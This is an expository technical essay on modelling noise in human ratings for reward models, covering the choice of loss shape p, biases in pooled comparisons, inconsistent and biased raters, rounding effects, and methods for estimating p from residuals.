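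It makes sense to choose p mainly for precision when raters are trying to report the same thing, as with factual accuracy. For humour, tone or offensiveness, the developer needs to decide how much each rater's opinion should count. The mean is the most defensible default if raters use the scale in similar ways and have little reason to exaggerate, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

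### What pooled comparisons recover

Training one reward model on many people's comparisons also summarizes their opinions, even though comparisons involve no p. If the five raters compared A with B directly, three would choose A, one would be indifferent and one would choose B. A reward model trained on those choices would rank A first, as the median does. The data would not show that the fifth rater cared four times as much as each of the first three.

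Siththaranjan and colleagues analyse this loss of information as a problem of "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's judgments but is not an input to the reward model, such as who is judging or which instructions they received. They prove that Bradley-Terry training, given unlimited data in which all pairs are equally common, ranks responses by Borda count, which is a response's average probability of beating the alternatives.

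Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well-off. Most of them would rather not see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that seeing it makes a response one point less valuable to 80% of users and ten points more valuable to the other 20%. The average user gains 1.2 points, so a reward model trained on accurate ratings with squared error would favour including the information. If users instead compared responses with and without it, 80% would choose the one without it.

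Borda count and the mean give the same ranking if hidden differences act like independent noise with the same distribution for every response. Otherwise the two rankings can differ, even when a majority prefers the response with the higher mean in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by mean from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

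In one real case of hidden context, people judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and the reward model had no information about which criterion applied. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a model trained only on the harmlessness judgments scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both kinds. However, the harmlessness-only model did no better than chance at judging helpfulness. A third model predicted a range of scores for each response. Ranking responses by the bottom of that range cut the rate from 25.1% to 13.4%, with only a small loss of helpfulness accuracy. This method guards more directly than a large p can against responses that some people would strongly reject.

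Aouad and colleagues give a starker example. People choose between a new option and an existing one that everyone values at 0. Seventy percent of people value the new option at 1, and the other 30% value it at −M. Each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model. If M is 10, the new option's average value is −2.3. Yet people choose it 51.2% of the time, because the 70% choose it with probability 0.73 and the others almost never do. Bradley-Terry training on the pooled choices therefore gives it a score of about +0.05, slightly above the existing option. Raising M to 1,000 would make the average far lower but leave the score almost unchanged.

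The problem arises because a person who already rejects an option nearly every time cannot express a stronger objection. Aouad and colleagues show that, for linear reward models and Gaussian data, pooled training recovers a weighted average of people's preferences. This average gives the least weight to the people whose choices are most predictable, who are often the people who care most.

Their remedy, the sign estimator, replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with one that counts wrongly predicted choices. It recovers the ranking by average utility if people's utilities are distributed symmetrically around the average. The utilities in the two-group example are not symmetric, and a slim majority of choices favour the new option, so the sign estimator also gets the ranking wrong.

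Aouad and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with 200 artificial personas, each based on a real person's survey answers. The personas' preferences were not exactly symmetric, but the method still reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from about 12% of pairs under standard training to 8%. When they increased the variance between personas twelvefold, disagreement was 18% with standard training and 11% with the method. A language model supplied the personas' preferences, so the results show that the method can work without exact symmetry but not how much it would help with real people.

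Pooled comparisons can also favour a response that nobody likes much. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three groups of equal size assign values to short, medium and long summaries. The first group values them at 0, 1 and 4, the second at 4, 1 and 0, and the third at 0, 1 and 0. Short and long summaries tie for the highest mean, 1.33, but Borda count puts medium first. The median of the three groups' values would also put medium first, so replacing comparisons with ratings doesn't change the outcome unless p is high enough.

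The result also depends on which responses people compare. In another of their examples, raising one response's share of the comparison data from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of two others, even with unlimited data. By contrast, the average of people's values for a response does not depend on which other responses are in the dataset.

### Ratings with no preference behind them

All these summaries depend on the assumption that a rating expresses an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some do not. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no view on, and that their answers may change almost at random when asked again. In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The median is 50, the mean 53 and the midrange 55. Any of these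 would look like a lukewarm opinion of the greeting, but the person probably had no opinion of it.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where the same person rated identical content at least 15 points apart. They judged that 57% of the cases reflected no real preference and 32% reflected a preference formed on the spot, such as one about whether a neutral answer on Kanye West as a role model was balanced or evasive. Because they selected these cases for their inconsistency, the percentages don't measure how common such ratings are overall.

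In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, inconsistent ratings did not cancel out as random noise. The less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale than the other half did, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The link between inconsistency and lower scores may be partly mechanical, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, an error mostly in one direction shifts the mean and can shift the median too, so changing p would not remove it.

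Asking some people to rate the same response twice would help identify these ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them or giving them less weight produces a better reward model.

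## Examining the ratings for departures from Gaussian noise

Changing p adjusts only the peak and tails of the assumed noise. Human ratings depart from Gaussian noise in several other ways, and some of these look like heavy tails once a developer pools all the residuals into one histogram. It is therefore safest to leave the pooled histogram until last:

1. Ask some people to rate the same response more than once, which measures their consistency without relying on a reward model.
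2. Plot the residuals for each rater separately, and then plot all of them against the predicted score.
3. Compute skewness and excess kurtosis within groups, such as one rater's ratings or all responses with predicted scores between 4 and 4.5. (Skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation, and is zero for symmetric errors.)
4. Compute the same figures for the whole pool.

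The residuals should come from ratings that the reward model was not trained on, because a network that has memorised its training ratings leaves residuals that are too small.

| Departure | How it shows | Does changing p help? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-number steps | Residuals fall on slanted parallel lines when plotted against the predicted score | No |
| Ends of the scale | Residuals spread less as predictions approach 1 or 5 | No |
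| Skew near the ends | A long tail points towards the middle of the scale | No, it changes the target |
| Random answers | A rater's scores hardly vary with the predicted score | Partly |
| Rater bias | One rater's residuals average well above or below zero | No |
| Unequal noise | Residuals spread more for some raters or items | Partly, but weighting works better |
| Occasional large errors | Heavy tails remain within each rater's own residuals | Yes |

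### Asking the same person twice

A residual contains the reward model's error as well as the rater's noise. *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (Jasberg and Sizov, 2017) shows that the expected squared residual is the variance of the person's ratings plus the squared gap between their average rating and the prediction. If a rater's standard deviation is 0.6 and the prediction is 0.8 below their average rating, the expected squared residual is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. It is also 1 if the rater's standard deviation is 1 and the prediction equals their average rating. Repeated ratings can separate these cases, because the difference between two ratings of the same response by the same person doesn't involve the model.

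Most of the evidence comes from research on recommender systems. Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009), in *I Like It... I Like It Not*, asked people to rate films in several sessions and found root-mean-square differences between sessions of 0.56 to 0.82 stars. A difference contains the noise of two ratings, so dividing by √2 gives a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 stars for one rating. In *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* (2012), 306 users of Moviepilot, a commercial film site with scores from 0 to 10 in half-point steps, gave 6,299 new opinions of films they had already rated. The typical inconsistency was about 1.2 points.

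Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, collected more repeats of fewer items. Sixty-seven people rated five film trailers five times each, which gave 1,675 ratings. About 35% of the users always gave the same score, about half used two different scores, and 15% used three or more.

Rounding can hide noise, so a person's scores can be identical even when their opinion varies. Suppose their opinion of a trailer varies with a standard deviation of 0.25 and they report the nearest whole number. If their average opinion is exactly 4, they have a 79% chance of giving the same score five times in a row. If it is 4.4, the chance falls to 13%, since many of their opinions now round to 5. Because of rounding, five whole-number ratings are also little evidence of the shape of one person's noise. Jasberg and Sizov model each person's ratings as Gaussian, but they could hardly test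 this assumption with their data.

Pairs of repeated ratings are also much less useful for choosing p than for measuring the amount of noise. Taking the difference within each pair cancels any skew and halves the excess kurtosis, so Laplace noise, with an excess kurtosis of 3, gives differences with an excess kurtosis of 1.5. Under Gaussian noise, 300 pairs would determine the standard deviation to within about 4%, but the standard error of the kurtosis would still be 0.28, and the halving makes any excess harder to detect against that error.

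If the interval between repeated ratings is short, people may remember their first answer and look more consistent than they are, but if it is long, their opinion may really change. Jasberg and Sizov kept the interval short and put distracting items between the repeats.

Repeated ratings also measure only how much people disagree with themselves. If a reward model gives each response one score for everyone, its residuals include disagreement between people too, so the noise in them can have a different shape. Ghafouri and colleagues selected repeated PRISM ratings of chatbot answers for their inconsistency, so those ratings don't show how errors are distributed among ordinary ratings.

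### Whole numbers and the ends of the scale

Rounding ratings to whole numbers can produce extreme kurtosis even when the underlying noise is Gaussian. Suppose the right score for a response is 4 and opinions vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.3. About 90% of the ratings will be 4, and the rest will be 3 or 5. The excess kurtosis of these ratings is 7.5, which suggests very heavy tails. If the right score were 4.5 instead, almost all the ratings would split evenly between 4 and 5, and the excess kurtosis would be about −2, lower than for any generalized Gaussian distribution.

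These effects largely average out over many responses whose right scores are spread evenly between whole numbers. With the same noise and accurate predictions, the pooled excess kurtosis would be −0.28. The figures for individual responses are still unreliable, so a developer should compare them with the same statistics from simulated ratings, made by adding Gaussian noise to the predicted scores, rounding the results, and cutting them off at 1 and 5. Only a clear difference between the real and simulated figures is evidence against Gaussian noise.

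The ends of the scale also limit the spread of the ratings. *Generalized Score Distribution* (Janowski, Ćmiel and colleagues, 2019) works out the limits for a five-point scale. If the mean rating is 3, the variance can range from 0 (everyone answers 3) to 4 (half answer 1 and half answer 5). If the mean is 1.1, the variance must lie between 0.09 and 0.39. Noise on a bounded scale therefore cannot have the same wide spread at every mean rating.

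Tests of video and sound quality often show a regular pattern. Nawała, Hoßfeld and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Analysis of Experiment Precision Measures and Methods for Experiments Comparison*, describe it with the formula

variance = a(5 − m)(m − 1),

where m is the mean rating of an item and a is a number between 0 and 1 for the whole experiment. The variance is greatest at the middle of the scale and falls to zero at both ends.

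Ratings follow this formula with a = 0.25 when each is 1 plus a binomial count, the number of successes in four independent trials with the same probability of success. As that probability rises, the mean rating moves towards 5 and the distribution changes shape.

| Mean rating | Variance | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 4.2 | 0.64 | −0.75 | 0.06 |
| 4.6 | 0.36 | −1.33 | 1.28 |
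| 4.8 | 0.19 | −2.06 | 3.76 |

Although the same process generated every rating, no single p describes them all. Matching the kurtosis would give p near 2.8 for responses in the middle of the scale and p near 0.9 for responses with a mean rating of 4.8.

Lowering p wouldn't fix the skew near the top either. For the responses with a mean of 4.6, 66% of the ratings are 5, so the best prediction rises to 4.76 at p = 1.5 and to 5 at p = 1. Both predictions are too high if the target is the mean.

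Pooling the residuals can hide skew completely. If half the responses have a mean rating of 4.6 and the other half have a mean of 1.4, the two halves are equally skewed in opposite directions. The pooled skewness is zero and the pooled excess kurtosis is 1.28, so the residuals look symmetric with moderately heavy tails. Grouping them by predicted score reveals the skew in each half.

### Does a rounded Gaussian fit?

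We can keep Gaussian noise on a five-point scale by assuming that each person has a continuous opinion, rounds it to the nearest whole number, and reports 1 or 5 if the opinion lies beyond the end of the scale. This is an ordered probit model. Its mean opinion can differ from the mean rating. If opinions have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the mean rating is only 4.62, since nobody can report a 6 to balance the 4s. *Generalised Score Distribution* (Ćmiel, Nawała and colleagues, 2022) criticises the model partly because this difference can be so large.

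They propose a distribution defined directly on the whole numbers. The Generalised Score Distribution has two parameters, the mean rating m and a confidence parameter ρ between 0 and 1. Its variance is

ρ × V_min + (1 − ρ) × V_max,

where V_min and V_max are the smallest and largest variances possible at that mean. For m = 3.4, the smallest is 0.24, when everyone answers 3 or 4, and the largest is 3.84, when everyone answers 1 or 5. With ρ = 0.9, the variance is 0.60. When the spread is below that of the binomial distribution, the model mixes the binomial with the narrowest possible distribution. When it is above, the model lets the binomial's probability of success vary at random, which produces a beta-binomial distribution.

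Nawała, Janowski and colleagues (2022), in *Generalised Score Distribution*, compared this model with the rounded Gaussian on 1,183,696 ratings from 33 experiments. Most experiments asked people to rate the technical quality of video or speech on a five-point scale. The researchers fitted each model separately to each clip's ratings and tested the fit. If a model were correct, about 5% of clips would fail a test at the 5% level by chance.

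In experiments that followed standard procedures closely, the results for the Generalised Score Distribution were consistent with the model being correct. The rounded Gaussian failed more often than a correct model would. A simpler version, which set the Gaussian's mean and variance to those of the observed ratings before rounding, did even worse. Ćmiel and colleagues report the same ordering for the 24 standard experiments, which contain 111,198 ratings of 3,643 clips.

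Neither the Generalised Score Distribution nor the rounded Gaussian fitted the ratings once Nawała and colleagues added experiments that departed from standard procedures, nor did either fit film ratings from MovieLens, a recommendation website. Sample size partly explains the MovieLens result. Its films had about 270 ratings each on average, compared with roughly 20 to 60 per clip in the standard experiments, and larger samples reveal smaller flaws in a model. But people also differ in their taste in films, whereas blurred or distorted video looks worse to almost everyone. Ratings of a chatbot's factual accuracy may resemble the video ratings, while ratings of its humour are probably closer to the film ratings.

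These experiments are good evidence against treating ratings as rounded Gaussian numbers, but they don't support choosing a lower p. Neither paper tested generalized Gaussian noise, and a symmetric distribution with a single scale parameter would still have the wrong spread and skew near the ends of the rating range.

The Generalised Score Distribution can also help when each response has few ratings. Nawała and colleagues drew small samples of ratings from 234 clips that each had at least 144. With samples of 12, 24 or 50, the fitted distribution generally predicted a clip's full set of ratings better than the sample frequencies did, and the advantage was greatest with 12. A developer could also use the distribution to check how skewed opinions of a response are, as long as it fits that kind of rating.

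### Biased and careless raters

Some raters score everything higher than others do. A developer can detect this by averaging each rater's residuals, provided all the raters see a similar mix of responses. If one rater's residuals average 0.7 over 100 ratings and everyone else's average close to zero, that rater is probably generous with scores.

Rater bias does not always change the shape of the tails. If the biases and the remaining noise are both Gaussian, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the pooled residuals are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.71. Estimating each rater's average shift can remove this bias, but changing p would not.

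A shift that all raters share is harder to find. Nawała and colleagues cite several studies in which crowdsourced ratings of media quality were higher than those from controlled experiments. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn the higher level, so its residuals would still average zero. Detecting the shift requires ratings from another source.

The ends of the scale also make generous raters look consistent, so a small spread is not enough to show that a rater was careful. Someone who gives every response a 4 without reading it would pass a test-retest check perfectly. The plot of residuals against predicted scores reveals such raters, because their residuals fall steadily as the predicted score rises.

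Random answers are one of the few problems that a lower p helps with. Someone who picks each of the five scores equally often has a mean of 3 and a variance of 2, whatever they are rating. Suppose that 90% of the ratings of a response have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 around the correct score of 4, and the other 10% are random. The mean is then 3.90 and the median is 3.99.

A smaller p helps only partly, because random answers pull good responses down and bad ones up, and some of that pull remains at any p above 1. If the same few people produce most of the random answers, identifying them is more direct than choosing a loss that reduces the influence of every distant rating. Filtering or reweighting their ratings is a separate remedy, but it risks suppressing raters who simply hold unusual opinions.

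### When unequal noise looks like heavy tails

The most misleading departure is unequal noise. Suppose every rater has Gaussian noise centred on the right score, but 90% of the ratings come from people with a standard deviation of 0.5 and 10% come from people with a standard deviation of 2. (This ignores rounding and the ends of the scale.) The pooled variance is

0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.625.

The fourth moment of a Gaussian is three times its squared variance, so the pooled fourth moment is

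3 × (0.9 × 0.0625 + 0.1 × 16) = 4.97.

Dividing the fourth central moment by 0.625² and subtracting 3 gives an excess kurtosis of 9.7. The correct shape for every individual rater is p = 2, but a generalized Gaussian needs p near 0.65 to match the kurtosis of the pool. A developer who looked only at the pool would therefore conclude that the noise was far more heavy-tailed than Laplace noise.

Pooled residuals can look non-Gaussian even when each rater's noise is Gaussian, because the variance can differ between raters. West (1987), in *On Scale Mixtures of Normal Distributions*, showed that generalized Gaussians with p from 1 up to 2 are mixtures of Gaussians with the same centre but different variances, and the same is true for smaller p. For example, if the variances follow an exponential distribution, the pooled errors follow a Laplace distribution exactly. Even unlimited pooled data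 could not distinguish these Gaussian raters from raters who all have Laplace noise.

Real raters seem to differ considerably in how consistently they rate. Jasberg and Sizov (2018), in *Neuroscientific User Models*, use repeated ratings of trailers and report that the spread of each person's ratings is roughly exponentially distributed across people, with many consistent people and a few erratic ones. Pooled ratings from such people would have heavier tails than a Gaussian even if each person's noise were Gaussian.

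The two explanations can be distinguished if the data record who gave each rating. Suppose each person in the example gave 50 ratings. If the noise is Gaussian but its standard deviation differs between people, most people's estimated standard deviations will fall near 0.5 and a minority will fall near 2. If everyone instead has the same generalized Gaussian noise with p = 0.65, the estimates will scatter around the pooled standard deviation of 0.79 without forming two groups.

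A second check is to subtract each person's average residual, divide by that person's standard deviation, and then pool the results. The excess kurtosis should fall close to zero if it came from unequal noise between raters, and stay high if each rater has heavy tails. The result is biased downwards when there are few ratings per person. For Gaussian ratings, the expected excess kurtosis is −0.55 with 10 ratings per person and −0.12 with 50. Simulated Gaussian ratings with the same number per person are therefore a fairer comparison than zero.

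Getting the explanation right improves precision. If a developer knows each rater's standard deviation, the best loss in the example is squared error with each rating weighted by one over the rater's variance. A careful person's rating then counts sixteen times as much as an erratic person's. The table compares other losses with this loss, using the earlier large-sample variance formula.

| Loss | Efficiency |
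|---|---|
| Weighted squared error | 100% |
| p = 1.35, no weights | 73% |
| p = 1, no weights | 60% |
| p = 2, no weights | 44% |

The best single value of p here is about 1.35. It improves greatly on squared error, which supports lowering p when nobody recorded who gave which rating. However, it is still much less precise than weighting, and it is far from the 0.65 suggested by the kurtosis. A few very large errors dominate the kurtosis, so matching it is a poor way to choose p, even when the only goal is protection against erratic raters.

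Noise may also differ between items. If some responses divide people and others don't, grouping by rater won't remove the heavy tails, but grouping by response, topic or length might. As with raters, a developer can model any difference in noise that depends on something in the data.

Sometimes the residuals have heavy tails however the developer groups the ratings. A normally careful person may misread one prompt in twenty or hit the wrong button, at moments that nothing in the data predicts, and their own residuals will then have heavy tails. A p below 2 suits this case well if the errors are roughly symmetric and the tails remain heavier than those of simulated Gaussian ratings on the same scale.

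## Estimating the shape parameter from data

When heavy tails make a p below 2 appropriate, its value can be chosen by comparing the full negative log-likelihood across candidates, with the scale refitted at each p. The p-norm losses can't be compared directly because their units change with p, from points at p = 1 to squared points at p = 2.

### A score that is comparable across p

At the best-fitting scale, which the earlier derivation gave as

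α^p = (p/n) Σ|e|^p,

the negative log-likelihood per rating simplifies to

log α + log(2Γ(1/p)/p) + 1/p.

We choose the p that minimises this score. Statisticians call this approach profile likelihood because it sets α to its best value at each p. For example, suppose five residuals are 0.2, −0.3, 0.1, −0.4 and 2.4, and we hold them fixed while p varies.

| p | p-norm loss | Fitted α | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
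| 0.5 | 3.49 | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 3.40 | 0.68 | 1.31 |
| 1.5 | 4.26 | 1.18 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 6.06 | 1.56 | 1.52 |

Laplace noise therefore fits these residuals better than Gaussian noise, and the lowest score, 1.27, occurs near p = 0.65. Rescaling the ratings can reverse the order of the raw losses, but it shifts all the scores by the same amount, so their order does not change.

The example also shows that five residuals are too few to estimate p reliably. Without the residual of 2.4, the score is 0.31 at p = 1 and 0.12 at p = 2, and it keeps falling as p grows. Removing that one rating therefore changes the estimate from 0.65 to infinity, which corresponds to uniform noise.

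### Kurtosis rules

Before computing was cheap, statisticians looked for formulas that turn the kurtosis of the residuals directly into a value of p. Write κ for the excess kurtosis plus 3, so that Gaussian noise has κ = 3. Thiart (1994), in *Aspects of Estimation in the Linear Model with Special Reference to Collinearity*, collects the main proposals:

- Harter's rule sets p = 1 if κ is above 3.8, p = 2 if it is between 2.2 and 3.8, and p = ∞ if it is below 2.2.
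- Barr's rule is p = 1 + 9/κ².
- Sposito's rule is p = 6/κ.
- The exact method, from Gonin and Money, finds the p for which the generalized Gaussian has kurtosis κ.

| Residuals | κ | Harter | Barr | Sposito | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.8 | ∞ | 3.78 | 3.33 | ∞ |
| Gaussian | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The five above | 4.52 | 1 | 1.44 | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| Laplace | 6 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 1 |
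| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 9 | 1 | 1.11 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

For Laplace noise, Barr's rule gives p = 1.25, while maximum likelihood gives p = 1, because Barr derived the rule from simulated regressions instead of from the noise density. Barr (1981), in *A Contribution to Adaptive Robust Estimation*, looked for the p that gave the most precise coefficients, measured by the determinant of their covariance matrix. With 25 observations and Laplace noise, that determinant was 28% smaller at p = 1.25 than at p = 1. The p that matches the noise distribution is best in large samples, but it is therefore not always best in small ones. Money, Affleck-Graves and colleagues (1982), in *The linear regression model*, also used simulations to compare six values of p, and proposed a rule based on kurtosis. For every non-Gaussian error distribution they tried, some p other than 2 improved on least squares.

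The rules depend on the kurtosis of the noise, which can be estimated only roughly from a sample. Thiart derives a large-sample variance of 24/n for the sample kurtosis of Gaussian noise and 1,188/n for Laplace noise. Laplace noise has a true kurtosis of 6. With 1,000 residuals, the standard error is 1.1, so an estimate one standard error too high or too low gives a shape parameter of 0.85 or 1.22 under Sposito's rule. With 30 residuals, the standard error is 6.3, which is larger than the true kurtosis.

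The sample kurtosis κ, measured around zero, also can't exceed the number of residuals, so with five residuals the exact method can't return a p below about 1.15, however extreme one of them is. Sposito, Hand and Skarpness (1983), in *On the efficiency of using the sample kurtosis in selecting optimal l_p*, examined how reliable it is to choose p this way. According to Thiart, they concluded that when the noise is long-tailed, identifying the best p between 1 and 2 requires a sample of at least 200.

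In simulations, Thiart compared least squares with 26 p-norm estimators, mostly on datasets of 30 observations and five explanatory variables. The p-norm estimators seemed to do better than least squares only under very long-tailed noise, such as the slash distribution (a Gaussian draw divided by a uniform one).

### Mineo's index

Fourth powers make the kurtosis depend heavily on a few large residuals. Mineo (2003), in *On the Estimation of the Structure Parameter of a Normal Distribution*, tests an index that uses only absolute values and squares. The procedure has two steps:

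1. Compute √(n Σe²) / Σ|e| from the residuals.
2. Find the p for which √(Γ(1/p)Γ(3/p)) / Γ(2/p) equals that number.

The second expression is 1.253 for Gaussian noise and 1.414 for Laplace noise. For the five residuals above, it is √30.3 / 3.4 = 1.619, which corresponds to p = 0.65. This is close to the likelihood estimate and far from the kurtosis estimate of 1.25.

Mineo compared this index with maximum likelihood on 1,000 simulated samples at each of several sizes, keeping p at or above 1. The table shows the average estimates.

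| Sample size | True p = 1.5: likelihood | True p = 1.5: index | True p = 2: likelihood | True p = 2: index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.89 | 1.58 | 2.30 | 1.81 |
| 50 | 1.80 | 1.54 | 2.48 | 2.08 |
| 100 | 1.61 | 1.49 | 2.26 | 2.04 |
| 200 | 1.55 | 1.49 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

The likelihood estimates are too high in small samples, so they understate how heavy the tails are. The averages make both methods look better than they are, because they leave out estimates above 10, which Mineo treated as infinite. With 20 Gaussian observations, 31% of the likelihood estimates were above 10 and 9% were at the lower limit of 1. For the index estimates, the figures were 6% and 18%. With 100 Gaussian observations, almost no estimates failed in either way.

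A third method, the conditional profile likelihood, adjusts the likelihood to account for estimating the other parameters. It returned p = 1 for 41% of Gaussian samples of size 50, and Mineo judged it inadequate.

Mineo prefers the index overall, which is reasonable for small samples, but its advantage does not hold for larger ones. At 200 observations, the two methods were about equally variable for Gaussian noise, and the likelihood method was more precise when the true p was 2.5 or more. At a true p of 3.5, its variance was 0.79, compared with 1.46 for the index.

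The R package normalp, documented in *Routines for Exponential Power Distribution* (Mineo, 2023), implements the index. Its function estimatep needs only a list of numbers and an estimate of their centre, so a developer can apply it to the residuals of any reward model. Another function, lmp, fits a linear regression, estimates p from its residuals, and flags difficult convergence.

### Refitting the model as p changes

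So far the residuals have stayed fixed, but a different p would produce a different reward model and therefore different residuals. A full profile likelihood refits the model each time:

1. Choose a grid of values, such as 1, 1.25, 1.5, 1.75, 2 and 3.
2. At each value, fit the model by minimising the p-norm loss.
3. Compute the fitted scale and the score from the residuals.
4. Compare the scores, noting how far the best one lies below the score at p = 2.

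The alternating method usually needs fewer fits. Zeckhauser and Thompson describe a version of it:

1. Fit the model with p = 2.
2. Hold its predictions fixed and find the p with the lowest score.
3. Refit the model at that p.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until p stops changing.

If each step finds its minimum on the same data, the score can never rise, because both steps minimise the same function. The method can still settle in a local minimum. Thiart describes a similar loop that updates p from the kurtosis instead. Gonin and Money reported that this loop settled in about four rounds, but nobody had proved that it converges. The argument that the score can't rise doesn't apply to it, because its two steps have different objectives.

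Starting from p = 2 is risky with either version. As Barr points out, outliers pull the fitted line towards them, so the residuals may look Gaussian even when the errors are not. The eight-point example in IMSL's documentation, which has one high point, shows the problem. The residuals have κ = 3.93 around the p = 1 line, which suggests heavy tails, but κ = 2.69 around the least-squares line, which suggests light ones. Sposito's rule would then raise p from 2 to 2.23. At p = 2.5, κ falls to 2.06 and the rule gives 2.9, so the loop moves p further from the values that would limit the outlier's influence.

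The likelihood scores for the same four fits are 1.41 at p = 1, 1.45 at p = 1.5, 1.46 at p = 2 and 1.44 at p = 2.5. These scores are too close to distinguish between the values of p with eight points. Trying several starting values, including p = 1, is an easy precaution.

### Judging p by the gain in likelihood

An estimate of p alone does not show how much better that value fits than p = 2. The full results of Zeckhauser and Thompson's economic regressions illustrate why this matters.

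| Data | Points | Fitted p | Intercept, p = 2 → fitted p | Slope, p = 2 → fitted p | Likelihood gain per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textile output per worker and wages, by country | 18 | 0.45 | 2.02 → 2.57 | 0.81 → 0.73 | 18% |
| US foreign aid and population, by country | 13 | 0.60 | 23.2 → 10.0 | 1.81 → 1.78 | 18% |
| US consumption and money supply, 1897–1958 | 62 | 0.50 | 7,813 → 6,615 | 1.31 → 1.34 | 38% |
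| US national income and money supply, 1897–1958 | 62 | 0.675 | 9,075 → 7,715 | 1.47 → 1.50 | 15% |

The intercepts changed by 15% to 57%, much more than the slopes. The textile regression uses logarithms, so the percentage change in its intercept depends on the units and means little. The last column is the n-th root of the ratio between the two likelihoods, minus 1. It corresponds to the difference in scores, so a score lower by 0.17 means the likelihood is about 18% higher per data point.

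To find out how much of this could be chance, Zeckhauser and Thompson simulated four regressions with 40 Gaussian errors each, so the true value of p was 2 in all four.

| Simulation | Fitted p | Likelihood gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.25 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 1.25 | 2.8% |
| 3 | 3.93 | 2.6% |
| 4 | 2.83 | 0.6% |

The estimates were far from 2, yet they fitted hardly better than 2 did. The likelihood is so flat around its maximum that quite different values of p describe 40 errors almost equally well. Zeckhauser and Thompson had first planned to use the fitted p as a measure of non-normality, and these results persuaded them to use the likelihood gain per point instead. The real data support the change. The textile data have the lowest p, but the consumption data show twice the gain. (Their text nevertheless calls the textile data the least suited to least squares, which doesn't match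 the gains in their own table.)

If the noise is Laplace, fitting p = 1 instead of p = 2 raises the likelihood by an average of 7.5% per rating in a large sample. If the true shape is 1.5, fitting that value instead of p = 2 raises it by only 1.0%, which is smaller than the gains that three of the four simulations produced by chance. The gains in the economic data were larger than Laplace noise would typically give.

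The gain per rating measures how much p matters, and the total gain measures the strength of the evidence. Under Gaussian noise, twice the total gain in log-likelihood roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so a total above 1.92 should occur about 5% of the time. The totals for the economic data were 3.0, 2.1, 19.9 and 8.6. The first two are only slightly above this threshold. The last two are well above it, but they probably overstate the evidence, because errors in yearly economic series tend to persist from one year to the next, so 62 of them carry less information than 62 independent errors would.

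If the true shape is 1.5, the expected total gain reaches 1.92 after roughly 200 independent ratings. With 100,000 ratings, even a gain of 0.01% per rating would be statistically significant, though it would make no practical difference. A developer with that much data should therefore look at the gain per rating.

### How precisely the data determine p

Bottazzi and Secchi (2008), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Symmetric and Asymmetric Exponential Power Distribution*, set out what theory guarantees for independent draws around a single centre:

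- The maximum likelihood estimates are consistent for every p above 0, which means that they approach the true values as the sample grows.
- If the centre is known, the estimates of p and α are also asymptotically normal and efficient for every p. Their errors follow a bell curve in large samples, with the smallest variance that theory allows.
- If the centre must be estimated too, the proof of normality and efficiency covers only p ≥ 2. Below 2, the likelihood's derivatives with respect to the centre are not smooth enough for the standard argument.

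At p = 0.5 and below, the usual formula for the precision of the centre breaks down altogether, because the information about it becomes infinite. The formula for the precision of p remains finite. Bottazzi and Secchi checked it on 10,000 simulated samples for each setting and found close agreement in large samples, even at p = 0.2. The variance of the estimate is approximately

p⁴ / (n[(1 + p)ψ′(1 + 1/p) − p]),

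where ψ′ is the trigamma function, the second derivative of log Γ. This gives the following standard errors.

| True p | 100 ratings | 1,000 ratings | 10,000 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

If the true value of p is 2, estimating it to within 0.1 with 95% confidence would take about 8,000 ratings. The table understates the error in small samples. With 100 observations and a true p of 1.4, a few enormous estimates made the average estimate 12% too high and the standard deviation meaningless. The bias fell to 3% with 200 observations and 0.6% with 800.

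The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but the errors in one person's ratings tend to be correlated. A developer can get a more realistic range for p by repeatedly drawing raters at random with replacement, keeping all of each rater's ratings together, and estimating p again from each sample.

Very small values of p cause a more serious problem. Bottazzi and Secchi's consistency proof restricts the parameters to a bounded region away from p = 0, and changing one of the five residuals shows why it has to. If the 0.2 becomes exactly 0, the score is −0.28 at p = 0.1 and −2.2 at p = 0.05, and it falls without limit as p approaches 0. This happens because the density at zero grows without limit, so a single perfect prediction outweighs all the other ratings. The likelihood then has no global maximum, though it may still have a good local one.

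A small p creates local optima at individual observations, so Bottazzi and Secchi started from a rough estimate based on moments, searched globally, and then searched separately between neighbouring observations.

Ratings can easily produce residuals of exactly zero. If the software caps predictions at 5, every rating of 5 for a response predicted at the cap has a residual of zero. The simplest protection is a lower limit on p, such as Mineo's limit of 1. Another is to replace the density with the probability of the interval that rounds to the observed rating, for example 3.5 to 4.5 for a rating of 4. This removes the spike because a probability cannot exceed 1.

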